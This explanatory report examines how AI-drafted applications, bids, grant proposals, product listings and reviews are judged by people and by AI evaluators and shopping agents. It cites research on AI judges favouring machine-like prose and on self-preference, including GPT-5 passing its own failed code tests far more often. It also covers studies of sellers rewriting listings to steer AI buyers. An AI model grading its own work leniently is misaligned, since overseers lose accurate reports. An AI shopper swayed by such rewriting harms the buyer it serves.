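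The warning probably deterred some people, but the figures only count applicants who admitted using AI. Those who used it despite the warning had good reason to deny it, so part of the drop may be due to more lying. Robie and colleagues also found no consistent link between admitted AI use and applicants' scores for job fit.

### What employers allow

Many employers that publish rules on AI now allow it for the written application and forbid it in tests and interviews. Anthropic, which makes Claude, adopted this position in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that in May the company still banned AI throughout the application process because it wanted to see how candidates communicate without help. Under Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), last updated that July, applicants should write the first draft of their CV and answers themselves and then refine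 it with Claude. They can also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but not to invent experiences. They can't use it in take-home tests or live interviews unless the company says so.

The company can't easily tell who wrote a first draft, so that part of the policy relies on trust. The ban on made-up experience is easier to enforce, because an interviewer can ask about the experience or call someone who was there.

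British public employers also concentrate on false claims. The UK Civil Service's *A candidate’s guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment* lets applicants use AI to improve an application but not to provide false or misleading information. Its *Guidance on the use of Generative AI (Gen AI)* for the Fast Stream, a graduate scheme, allows AI for preparation but forbids it during the tests. The Judicial Appointments Commission, which selects judges, treats a breach of its AI policy as a question of integrity, and its *Using artificial intelligence (AI)* says that a candidate who uses AI to invent or embellish experience may be disqualified. The Scottish Government warns in its *Recruitment* guide that it will withdraw applications that present other people's experiences, or AI-generated ones, as the applicant's own. That seems the right way to frame the offence, because claiming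 someone else's experience is no better than claiming experience that an AI made up.

Some employers welcome help with wording. The University of Plymouth's *Candidate application guidance* says the university will "fully support anything that helps you present your experience clearly and confidently". The university then looks for specific examples in the application and at interview.

The clearest ban covers the essay questions on US federal job applications. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has applicants certify that their answers are in their own words and that they used neither AI nor a consultant, which at least treats AI and paid human help alike. But the answers are optional and unscored, and agencies should treat them like a cover letter, according to the official guidance quoted in Virginia Tech's *New Questions on Federal Job Applications*. A later OPM bulletin requires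 agencies to include the questions for most grades, but forbids them to screen anyone out for leaving the answers blank. Honest applicants who write badly can therefore skip the essays, but a hiring manager may still read polished essays from applicants who falsely certified that they wrote them unaided. Meanwhile, OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* advises agencies to adopt AI at every stage of hiring.

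None of these employers requires applicants to use AI. Anthropic comes closest, since it wants people who are good at working with AI and sometimes allows Claude in a coding test. The University of Warwick's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the recruitment process and guidance for candidates* suggests that employers consider listing "AI literacy" as a desirable skill, which would not require anyone to use a chatbot to apply.

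These organisations are not a fair sample, because many are public bodies or universities, which tend to publish their rules. Few explain in their rules how they would catch a breach. In *The Rise of AI in the Recruitment Process*, Washington State University advises its own recruiters against AI detectors, saying they make too many mistakes. Even the best detectors often flag the kind of editing that Anthropic allows.

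### Testing the applicant directly

Employers can avoid much of this by watching candidates work, interviewing them properly and checking their records. Michelle Radman, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, says employers are moving away from polished answers and towards seeing how candidates think and apply their skills in real time.

A *structured interview* asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. In 2022, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. Structured interviews predicted it best, with an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. These studies mostly predate chatbots, so the figures may be too high for a video interview in which the candidate can read answers off a screen. The accountancy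 firm Saffery holds its final interview day in person and bars AI from every exercise, according to its *How to use GenAI in your Early Careers application*.

Interviews take a lot of staff time, though. If two interviewers spent an hour with each of the 141 applicants for a typical British graduate job, they would need 282 hours between them, compared with 20 hours for ten finalists. More than half of the employers surveyed by the recruitment-software company Greenhouse had added an extra human interview, which slows hiring, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026).

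Most employers will therefore interview only a shortlist, and they still need a way to choose it. If a hiring tool that favours machine-like prose ranks Ruth eleventh, she won't get the chance to do well in an interview.

The employer can reduce this problem by collecting less prose at the start. The application form could have separate boxes for each job's dates, the sales target, the sales achieved and the name of a manager who can confirm them. A chatbot can do little to improve these entries, so Ruth's and Tom's forms would look much alike, as they should, because their records are about equally good.

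Forms like this make lying about the numbers more tempting. The employer should say from the start that it will check the finalists' figures, and then check them. OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* similarly tells agencies to rely less on applicants' self-ratings and more on structured interviews or on experts who review their CVs.

Verified records have limits too. Many former employers will confirm only dates and a job title. Beginners have little to verify, and in Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers had applied for jobs on the site but never won one. Employers who relied on records alone would keep hiring people who had been hired before. A short supervised task gives beginners a way to show what they can do.

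Whether applicants may use AI in a work test should depend on the job. If a copywriter will use a chatbot every day, the employer can give all the candidates the same chatbot and an hour to write an advertisement. This shows how well each candidate works with the tool, and no one has an advantage from paying for a better one. If the job involves calming angry customers on the telephone, candidates should do the exercise without AI. A supervised writing test without AI can also shut out a dyslexic applicant who relies on software to write and would be free to use it at work. The employer should allow that software in the test unless the job requires unaided writing.

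## Should AI evaluators of bids and grant proposals ignore AI drafting?

An AI evaluator scoring a bid for a contract should ignore whether AI drafted it. The buyer is paying for a service, and the winning firm has to deliver what it promised regardless of who wrote the bid. A public buyer may also break the law if it awards points for writing style when its published criteria don't include it. Grant proposals are a harder case, because a funder is choosing a research team partly for its ideas.

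### How a buyer scores a tender

Suppose a government department wants a firm to maintain the lifts in its buildings. It publishes an invitation to tender, which describes the work, lists the criteria and states how much each one counts. Here quality is worth 60 points and price 40. Evaluators mark each firm's plan out of five, and the firm's total is

60 × (quality mark ÷ 5) + 40 × (lowest price ÷ the firm's price)

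Two firms, Ash and Beech, both promise to send an engineer to any broken lift within four hours. Ash's manager writes its bid and asks for £500,000. Beech has a chatbot draft its bid and asks for £520,000. If both plans deserve a 4, Ash gets 88 points and Beech gets 86.5, so Ash wins. If an AI evaluator gives Beech an extra quarter of a mark for machine-like prose, Beech's total rises to 89.5. Beech then wins, and the department pays £20,000 more for the same service.

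Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires public buyers to treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies different treatment. Buyers must also set clear criteria that relate to the contract, and tell bidders how important each one is. EU law imposes similar duties. In *Lianakis* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Greek town could not apply weightings and sub-criteria it had not told bidders about beforehand.

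A bonus for machine-like prose works much like an unpublished sub-criterion, so Ash would have an argument, though it might not win. No court seems to have ruled on a style preference in an AI evaluator, and human evaluators have presumably always scored well-written bids a little higher. The department could reply that Beech explained its plan more clearly. Ash would also have trouble proving its case, because a model's written reasons can leave out factors that affected the score.

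### Do AI evaluators favour AI-drafted proposals?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which AI evaluators score human and AI drafts of the same tender bid. The closest procurement study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), is about exam answers by candidates for Poland's procurement appeals board.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of proposals. For each of eight research projects, a researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one too, from the same title, background and goal. ChatGPT corrected the typos in the human plans, so spelling mistakes can't explain the results. Four scientists and two newer AI models marked all 32 plans from 1 to 5, without being told who had written them.

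| Reviewer | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four scientists | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The scientists preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, while the AI reviewers preferred the AI plans in all eight. Both AI reviewers correctly identified the author of every plan. But they gave ChatGPT's plans the highest marks, so Claude wasn't favouring writing by its own model family.

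The AI reviewers' preference for the AI plans was largest on clarity and resource planning, at 1.1 to 1.2 points, and smaller on methods and feasibility, at 0.6 to 0.75. This may be partly because the AI reviewers checked that plans covered each item in the marking scheme without asking whether the content made sense. The scheme gave top marks for resources to plans that specified data, software and computing needs precisely, and the AI plans listed tools exhaustively. The scientists thought some AI plans listed irrelevant tools and had unrealistic timetables. Tenders are open to the same problem, because every bidder can see the criteria and a chatbot can easily write a paragraph addressing each one.

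If a preference of 0.9 marks carried over to the lift contract, Beech would beat Ash at any price below about £685,000. This illustrates what such a gap would cost, but it is a poor forecast because the study covered only eight projects, the plans were one page long, and the four scientists used as the standard of comparison often disagreed. A real tender is longer and contains more hard facts, such as staff numbers and response times, so style might matter less.

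*FundingClaw* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that write whole grant proposals. It reports that three AI judges ranked proposals from three models in much the same order and didn't systematically favor their own. All of those proposals were machine-written, so the check couldn't have revealed a shared preference for machine-written text over human writing.

Liu and colleagues' experiment, together with the earlier results on CVs and product descriptions, gives buyers enough reason to expect some preference for AI drafting until they have tested their own evaluators. The size of that preference in tendering is unknown.

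### How good are AI evaluators at the rest of the job?

A small bonus for style distorts a ranking more when the evaluator's scores are close together. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open-weight models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B. On a six-point scale, the standard deviation was about 0.8 for the human reviewers' scores and about 0.3 for Gemma's. An extra 0.3 points would lift an average proposal above roughly five-sixths of the others in Gemma's ranking, but would matter much less among the human scores.

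The ranking was only slightly informative. Gemma's scores would match the human reviewers' preference between two proposals 57% to 61% of the time. However, an individual reviewer's scores correlated only slightly better with another reviewer's (0.24) than with Gemma's (0.19). The models also saw only part of each application. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using such scores to find the weakest proposals or to replace one of several first-round reviewers, with people making the final decisions.

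AI evaluators can also overlook serious flaws. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) took six real British proposals and planted faults in them or in the funding calls they answered, for example by removing key staff or cutting the justification for costs. The AI reviewers missed nearly four in five of the faults. When the fault was a weaker team, they clearly identified it in only 75 of 889 reviews. The study used one fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But a buyer whose evaluator misses gaps in a team and rewards tidy writing will often choose the wrong firm.

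### More proposals, and some AI evaluators

Funders have a strong reason to automate. Competitive applications to UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, have nearly doubled since 2017, while the share that win funding has fallen from 36% to 19%, according to figures that Thorne and colleagues cite. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 council meeting. By September it had received more than 35,000 for the January 2027 meeting, with small-business applications still to come, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Its review panels now discuss about a third of applications, instead of the usual half. NIH doesn't attribute the rise to AI, and the British increase began before ChatGPT existed.

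The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses language models to sort proposals. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), two human experts briefly review the lowest-scoring ones, and the foundation rejects a proposal at that stage only if the model and both experts rate it weak. This protects a good proposal that the model scores low for its plain prose, but a weak, polished one can still take up a place in the full review.

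*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes a system that summarises applications from companies seeking public money to expand abroad, looks for inconsistencies and suggests preliminary scores. There is much less public evidence about AI scoring of tenders than of funding applications. Counts of AI-drafted bids are also missing, although the British government expects AI to increase the number of bids and tells buyers to plan for this.

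### The British rule: ask, but don't score the answer

The UK government published its guidance in March 2024 as *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024). The current version, *PPN 017* (2025), covers purchases that central departments and their agencies have begun since 24 February 2025. Other public bodies may choose to follow it.

Bidders may use AI, and the government compares the risks to those of hiring a bid writer. Buyers can choose to ask whether and how a firm used AI to prepare its tender, and whether anyone checked the result for accuracy, but the answers "should not be scored or taken into account when assessing a tender". A separate question covers whether AI is part of the service itself. Buyers can score answers to other questions about AI if the questions are relevant to the contract and the tender documents explain the scoring.

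A buyer that learns of AI drafting may carry out extra checks in proportion to the risk, such as a site visit, a presentation or a request for supporting documents. It must not ask questions or interpret answers in a way that discriminates between suppliers.

This rule is close to right but has two gaps. First, if the department visits only the firms that admit using AI, honest firms face extra work that a firm hiding its use avoids. Checking every leading bidder would prevent that. Second, an AI evaluator can still reward Beech's prose without seeing the answer. The guidance tells buyers not to rely on AI systems to make decisions for them, but it has no specific safeguard against this problem.

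### The NIH rule: no applications substantially developed by AI

NIH took a stricter approach for applications due from 25 September 2025. Under its notice NOT-OD-25-132 (NIH, 2025), it does not regard an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. NIH will not consider such applications (*Apply Responsibly*, 2025). If NIH detects AI after awarding a grant, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, refuse costs or end the grant. Each lead researcher may also submit no more than six applications a year, with a few kinds of grant exempt.

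The agency gives originality and workload as its reasons. AI had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 applications in one round. But only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, so the limit stops extreme cases but does little to reduce the total number of applications.

In May, NIH (2026) restated both rules without loosening them. It confirmed that researchers may use AI to edit or polish text, and asked them to describe clearly how they used it. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, updated in June, lists the policy as still in effect and requires researchers to certify that AI did not substantially develop their application.

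The British and American rules act at different stages:

| Rule | Stage | Does AI drafting count? |
|---|---|---|
| British disclosure questions | Triage | Yes, the answer can lead to extra checks |
| British scoring of tenders | Merit | No |
| NIH rule on AI-developed applications | Eligibility | Yes, it can rule an application out |
| NIH limit of six a year | Eligibility | No, the limit applies to everyone |

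NIH can enforce the limit without a detector, as arXiv can with its cap on submissions. Enforcing the rule on AI-developed applications does require one, and NIH says it uses detection software. But the rule is about ideas, and detectors analyze wording, so they may miss a chatbot's idea if a researcher restates it in plain English. The notice doesn't define "substantially", and the best detectors often flag the kind of editing that NIH allows. An applicant who honestly describes heavy AI use, as NIH asks, gives NIH evidence for rejecting the application.

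The argument for some rule of this kind is stronger for grants than for tenders, because a team that can't come up with its own idea may be unable to rescue the project when the first experiment fails. But NIH could test this more directly by asking the lead researcher to explain the idea and its weak points in a short interview. And if a chatbot proposes an excellent experiment that a capable team can run, patients lose out when the funder refuses to read the proposal.

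AI drafting might also affect which ideas receive money. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, compared proposals by the same researcher, using data from two American universities. Proposals whose abstracts showed more signs of AI more closely resembled work the agency had recently funded. At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement also had a 4-point higher chance of funding than those with low involvement, but there was no such link at the National Science Foundation. These are correlations, and researchers may use AI more for their safer projects. NIH has banned its reviewers from using AI since 2023, so AI evaluators' preferences are unlikely to explain the higher chance of funding there. A funder worried about sameness should give points for novelty, which would count against a derivative proposal whether or not AI drafted it.

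### What the department should ask Ash and Beech

Ash and Beech both claim to have twelve engineers who can reach any of the buildings within four hours. The department should put the same questions to each firm and announce in the invitation how it will use the answers. Suppose it gets these:

| Question | Ash, written by its manager | Beech, drafted by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: which engineers are free to do this work? | Four of the twelve, because eight work full-time at a hospital | All twelve |
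| Evidence: how often did they arrive within four hours last year? | 71% of call-outs, according to its logs | 96% of call-outs, according to its logs |
| Liability: what happens if they are late? | Accepts a deduction for each late visit, and is insured | The same |

Beech is now the safer choice and may be worth the extra £20,000. If the two firms' answers were swapped, Ash would be safer. Knowing which bid a chatbot had drafted would not help the department in either case. Since AI evaluators can miss a weak team, a person should read the staff lists and call a current customer of each firm.

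A chatbot might have changed Beech's "four hours" to "two hours" because that sounded better, without anyone at the firm noticing. Beech would still be bound by the promise, but deductions for late visits would not help someone stuck in a lift. The department should therefore ask a manager at each firm to confirm every commitment and show that the price covers it.

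## Should AI shopping assistants ignore who wrote the listing?

Ruth needs a kettle and asks an AI shopping assistant to buy her a good one. The assistant may read the sellers' descriptions, customer reviews, and articles comparing kettles. It should ignore who wrote the descriptions, because Ruth is buying the kettle and will probably never read them. But a review is worth something only if a real person used the kettle. For an article, the assistant needs to know whether anyone tested the kettles and whether a seller controls the site.

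### Descriptions

Suppose one seller lists a kettle as "1.7 litres, 3 kW, two-year guarantee" and another has a chatbot turn the same facts about its kettle into a paragraph about better mornings. The assistant should take the same three facts from each listing and treat the kettles as equal. If the chatbot's paragraph also mentions a removable filter, the assistant can fairly prefer that kettle, as long as it does have the filter.

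Current models don't seem to read listings this way. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, models chose machine-written product descriptions much more often than people did. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how AI agents choose between software tools such as weather services, and found that all five models favoured sales copy over a neutral description. The study focused on praise that makes no checkable claim, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool".

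People wrote praise like that long before chatbots did, so an assistant that ignored only who wrote the listing would still be influenced by it. The assistant should ignore the praise as well.

### Search comes before choice

A large shop may sell thousands of kettles, so a search program usually picks a shortlist for the assistant to read. Many of these programs turn the request and each listing into long lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to get a score. The assistant never reads the listing for a kettle that misses the shortlist, so judging fairly can't help that kettle.

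In 2024 Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that search models tended to rank machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning, a tendency known as *source bias*. They also built Cocktail, a test collection that pairs human passages with rewrites by a language model. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran 13 search models on 14 of its datasets. They measured who had written the top five results, giving the result in place *i* a weight of

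1 / log₂(1 + *i*)

First place therefore counts 1, second 0.63 and fifth 0.39. The bias is the human share of the total weight minus the machine share. If machine passages take first, third and fifth place and human ones take second and fourth, the bias is −0.28.

Five of the models were trained mainly on passages that people had marked as relevant to a search. All five favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, with biases from −0.01 to −0.34, and 61 of the 70 results were statistically significant. Results for the other eight models were mixed. One of them, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 datasets.

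The researchers then trained SimCSE on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of searches and relevant passages. Afterwards it favoured machine text on 13 datasets and showed no preference on the remaining one. Dai and colleagues had suggested that search models favour machine text because they are built much like the language models that write it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the training didn't change SimCSE's design.

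Huang and colleagues attribute the bias to the training examples. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant are more predictable to a language model than the rest and use slightly more specific words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a model that learns to reward these features will also reward machine text. The training experiment is good evidence that relevance examples can cause the bias, but there is weaker evidence that these two features are responsible. The correlation between how surprising a passage is to a language model and its score was only about −0.02 to −0.03. Other features must matter too, as the researchers acknowledge. The preference survived when they made the machine passages longer, so length doesn't explain it.

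None of the 14 datasets is a shop's catalogue. Shops may also rank products by sales, price and advertising, which could outweigh a small bias in the text score. The results are probably a better guide to what happens when Ruth's assistant searches the web for articles about kettles.

### What sways an AI shopper

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop called ACES. Each page showed eight Amazon listings for one kind of product, such as toothpaste or washing machines. They randomly varied the order, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, then asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one of the eight products. They created 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product.

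They analysed the choices with a standard model in which every product has a score *U*, and the chance that the assistant buys product *j* is

exp(*U*ⱼ) / (exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈))

Price, rating, position and badges each raise or lower a product's score. Adding *b* to the score multiplies the product's odds by exp(*b*). For Gemini, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop adds 1.897, which multiplies the odds by 6.7. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises its chance to about 43%.

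| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The price row is calculated from the researchers' estimates. All three models give more weight to an extra tenth of a star than to a 10% discount, which many buyers would find odd.

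Claude was about five times as likely to buy a product from the middle of the top row as from the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position hardly helped, but telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge. Ruth can therefore improve her assistant's choices somewhat by saying what she cares about. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose between Amazon sellers, sometimes with instructions to focus on price or delivery time. It suggests that assistants built around the buyer's interests could counter Amazon's own choice of default seller.

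Researchers have built other tests of how easily AI shoppers can be steered. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market where AI agents act for both customers and businesses. Researchers can use it to measure how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes a study called ABxLab, in which prices, ratings, order and brief sales nudges shifted agents' choices in large and predictable ways. None of these influences depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the listing.

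### What a seller gains by rewriting

Allouah and colleagues also measured how much a seller could gain by having AI rewrite a description. They recorded what each model bought in 200 trials, then randomly picked one product that had sold at least once. They showed a second AI the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share. It rewrote the product's description to appeal to the AI buyer, with instructions not to invent features. They then repeated the same 200 trials.

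The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But the rewrite made no statistically significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and buyer. In the other six, the gain ranged from 9 points to nearly 24, and the largest was for an iPhone cover sold to Gemini.

These gains don't measure bias towards machine-like prose, because the rewriting AI knew which rivals were selling well and may have moved useful facts to the front. A human copywriter with the same information might have done as well, but the study didn't include one.

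Also, only one seller in each test rewrote its description. Market shares add up to 100%, so if all eight sellers did it, their average gain would be zero and they would all have paid for the rewriting. They might soon have to pay again, because a model update can change which products the assistant picks. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and market shares moved substantially between products.

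### Reviews and the law on fakes

Sellers have a strong motive to fake reviews for AI shoppers. Allouah and colleagues estimate that a seller whose number of reviews doubled could raise its price by 17% to 37%, depending on the model, without losing sales. Raising the average rating helps even more. Suppose 80 customers give a kettle 3.8 stars on average, and the seller adds 20 fake five-star reviews, which raises the average to 4.04. If the estimates hold for a change that large, a kettle that had a 10% chance of being bought would now have a chance of between 27% and 45%.

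In the United States, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, has banned fake reviews since October 2024. The text, attached to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), forbids a business to write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents any of these:

- that the reviewer exists
- that the reviewer used the product or otherwise had experience with it
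- what the reviewer's experience was

A business also breaks the rule if it buys a review that it knew or should have known was fake in one of these ways. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

The three tests don't mention AI. When the FTC announced the rule, it gave "AI-generated fake reviews" as an example of reviews by someone who does not exist, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024). The offence is inventing the customer, whether or not the seller uses a chatbot to do it.

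The rule doesn't seem to require customers to choose their own words either. In the explanation published with it, *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the FTC says that a business that supplies the text of a testimonial (a customer's endorsement used as advertising) should have a reasonable basis for believing that the text is true of the person giving it. That is a sensible standard for AI-written reviews too.

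Under the rule, a shop that only hosts fake reviews on its site isn't liable for them and has no duty to investigate, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Staff Issues FAQs on the “Fake Review” Rule* explains. An assistant therefore can't assume that a review is genuine just because a reputable shop displays it.

#### Enforcement so far

The agency first acted in December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Crowell's *Keeping it Real* (2025). In April 2026 it brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children taller. The FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on its website, and that bots had posted software-generated comments from fake profiles on Facebook and Instagram. The company and its two owners settled, and the FTC's final order requires them to pay $750,000. In May the Justice Department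 and Illinois sued Premium Home Service under the same rule, and Minnesota filed a similar suit, according to LexBlog's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026).

The TruHeight case shows why an assistant shouldn't trust reviews just because humans wrote them. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), FTC commissioners Ferguson and Meador cite the complaint's charge that some reviews "were not written or created by actual, existing consumers". Employees wrote those reviews, so a filter that removed only machine-written text could have left them all in place.

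Checking that the reviewer bought the product would have caught the employees, but not the real customers to whom TruHeight allegedly offered refunds or discounts for five-star reviews on sites such as Amazon. The rule separately forbids rewards that depend on whether a review is positive or negative.

### Articles that compare products

An article comparing ten kettles is useful to Ruth's assistant if someone tested them. If a journalist measured the boiling times and had a chatbot write up the results, the article is good evidence, while one that only rephrases the sellers' claims adds nothing new, even if a person wrote it.

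Machine writing worsens the old problem of mistaking repetition for agreement. A single test can now turn up in dozens of cheaply produced articles, and an assistant that counts articles will count them as dozens of people agreeing. It should trace each claim to the test behind it and count that test once. This matters more if the search program already ranks machine-written pages higher.

The assistant should also find out who owns the site. The same FTC rule bars a business from passing off a site it controls as an independent reviewer of products like its own. The agency's example is a group of trampoline sellers who ran trampoline review sites they presented as impartial. It took action against them in 2017, before chatbots could have written the reviews.

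### A real customer's review, polished by AI

Suppose Omar bought the kettle Ruth is considering. His English is shaky, so he types "lid leak after 3 month, shop not answer" and asks a chatbot to tidy it up. The chatbot returns "The lid began to leak after three months, and the shop did not reply." Ruth's assistant should give this the same weight as Omar's own version, because he is a real person who used the kettle and the lid did leak.

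But the chatbot might have returned "The lid developed a minor leak, but the kettle still boils quickly." Omar never said the leak was minor or that the kettle boils quickly. The FTC distinguishes a reviewer's opinion from their experience, meaning what happened when they used the product. Here the chatbot would have changed the account of Omar's experience. The rule wouldn't make Omar liable, because it covers businesses and people who sell reviews, but Ruth would still be misled.

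A detector can't separate the two versions, because AI edited both, so the shop shouldn't delete a review just because a detector flags it.

The shop could instead ask Omar to approve the final wording, and publish his original alongside it. It could also ask him separately how long he has had the kettle, what went wrong and whether he would buy it again. The assistant could then check his answers against the order record and count complaints by customer, so that a well-written review of a leaking lid counts as only one complaint.

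## What reduces the preference, and at what cost?

An employer can weaken a screener's preference for machine-like prose, but no method has reliably removed it. Some of the most effective methods also make the screener worse at picking the better candidate. The methods range from changing the model's input, which is easiest, to changing the model itself.

### Hiding the label

Deleting Tom's tick-box answer removes the label effect only if no other label reaches the screener, and other labels are easy to miss. Popov put author labels in file names, and Claude scored one text, about chess, 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival company's model as the author. A CV saved as "Tom_CV_ChatGPT_final" is labelled even if the form has no question about AI.

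Hiding labels also makes the employer's choice of model matter less. The University of Zurich reports that the four models in Germani and Spitale's study agreed with one another more than 90% of the time when the prompt named no source, and less often when it named one.

This costs little, because the employer can keep the answers elsewhere, but it leaves the style effect untouched.

### Telling the model to ignore authorship

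Xu and colleagues told each model not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the CVs, and to "focus only on the quality of the content". After adjustment for quality, GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to 61%, Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 60%. With the instruction, GPT-4o still picked its own summary about 80% of the time, and Llama 3.3 picked its own about 65% of the time.

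An extra sentence in the prompt costs almost nothing, so an employer may as well include one, but can't rely on it to work. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reminded a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that judges tend to favour their own work. The reminder corrected none of the cases in which the model had wrongly preferred its own news summary.

One possible reason is that the instruction addresses the wrong fault. If a screener rates machine-like prose higher for its style, as the evidence on shared preferences suggests, the rating may not depend on who wrote the text, so an instruction to ignore authorship may not change it.

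### Scoring against a fixed rubric

A rubric replaces the question "which candidate is stronger?" with a list of criteria, but broad criteria do very little by themselves. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five models compared 400 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. Having the models score five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, before giving a verdict changed their agreement with people by between −1 and +2 percentage points, which could be chance.

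Soumik also measured the effect of formatting directly, by showing the models the same content as plain prose and with headings and bullet points. Four of the five models strongly preferred the formatted version. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap between the formatted version's share of choices and the plain version's from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

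Claude's agreement with people rose most, from 58% to 69.5%, with a method that combined a rubric with reasoning and showed every pair in both orders. Its preference for formatting also rose slightly, to 0.73, so a screener can become more accurate overall without becoming less swayed by style.

The same combination did badly on 200 trickier pairs, in which one answer was clearly better but the other was superficially appealing. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.5%. The method declares a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of the answers, so it discarded some correct verdicts.

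Some models favoured their own work even when the criteria were narrow. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no criteria that software could check, such as whether a text contained no commas or a program passed a certain test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. Strong models' mistakes may be harder to spot, but the ratio was still mostly between 7 and 15 when the researchers compared code of similar difficulty. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so these errors were rare.

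On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100. Criteria about communication were among the most prone to this bias. An employer should therefore expect more bias on "communicates well" than on "states last year's sales". Dropping the vague criteria would reduce the bias, but an employer filling a sales job may need to know whether someone communicates well.

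Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when models compared two answers directly than when they judged each answer separately. An employer that still wants direct comparisons can split each one into separate criteria. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models choose a winner on each of five criteria and let the majority decide. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, though most of the improvement came from one model, whose bias fell by 70%. The models remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, without splitting up the criteria, sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

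### Extracting the facts

The employer can go further and hide the prose from the screener. One program reads each CV and fills in a form with job titles, dates, sales targets and sales achieved, and the screener scores only the form.

The story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues resembles the second step, because the judges saw none of the models' own wording. When the sets of ingredients had no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher scores on average. But some models chose better sets, and some judges were stricter. After adjusting for both, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the researchers found a self-preference of 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. Including those two judges raised it to 0.18 points.

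A simple classifier could still identify which of the ten models had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A form can therefore contain clues to its author without the screener favouring that author. The experiment included no human-made sets, though, so it is better evidence about self-preference than about Ruth's problem.

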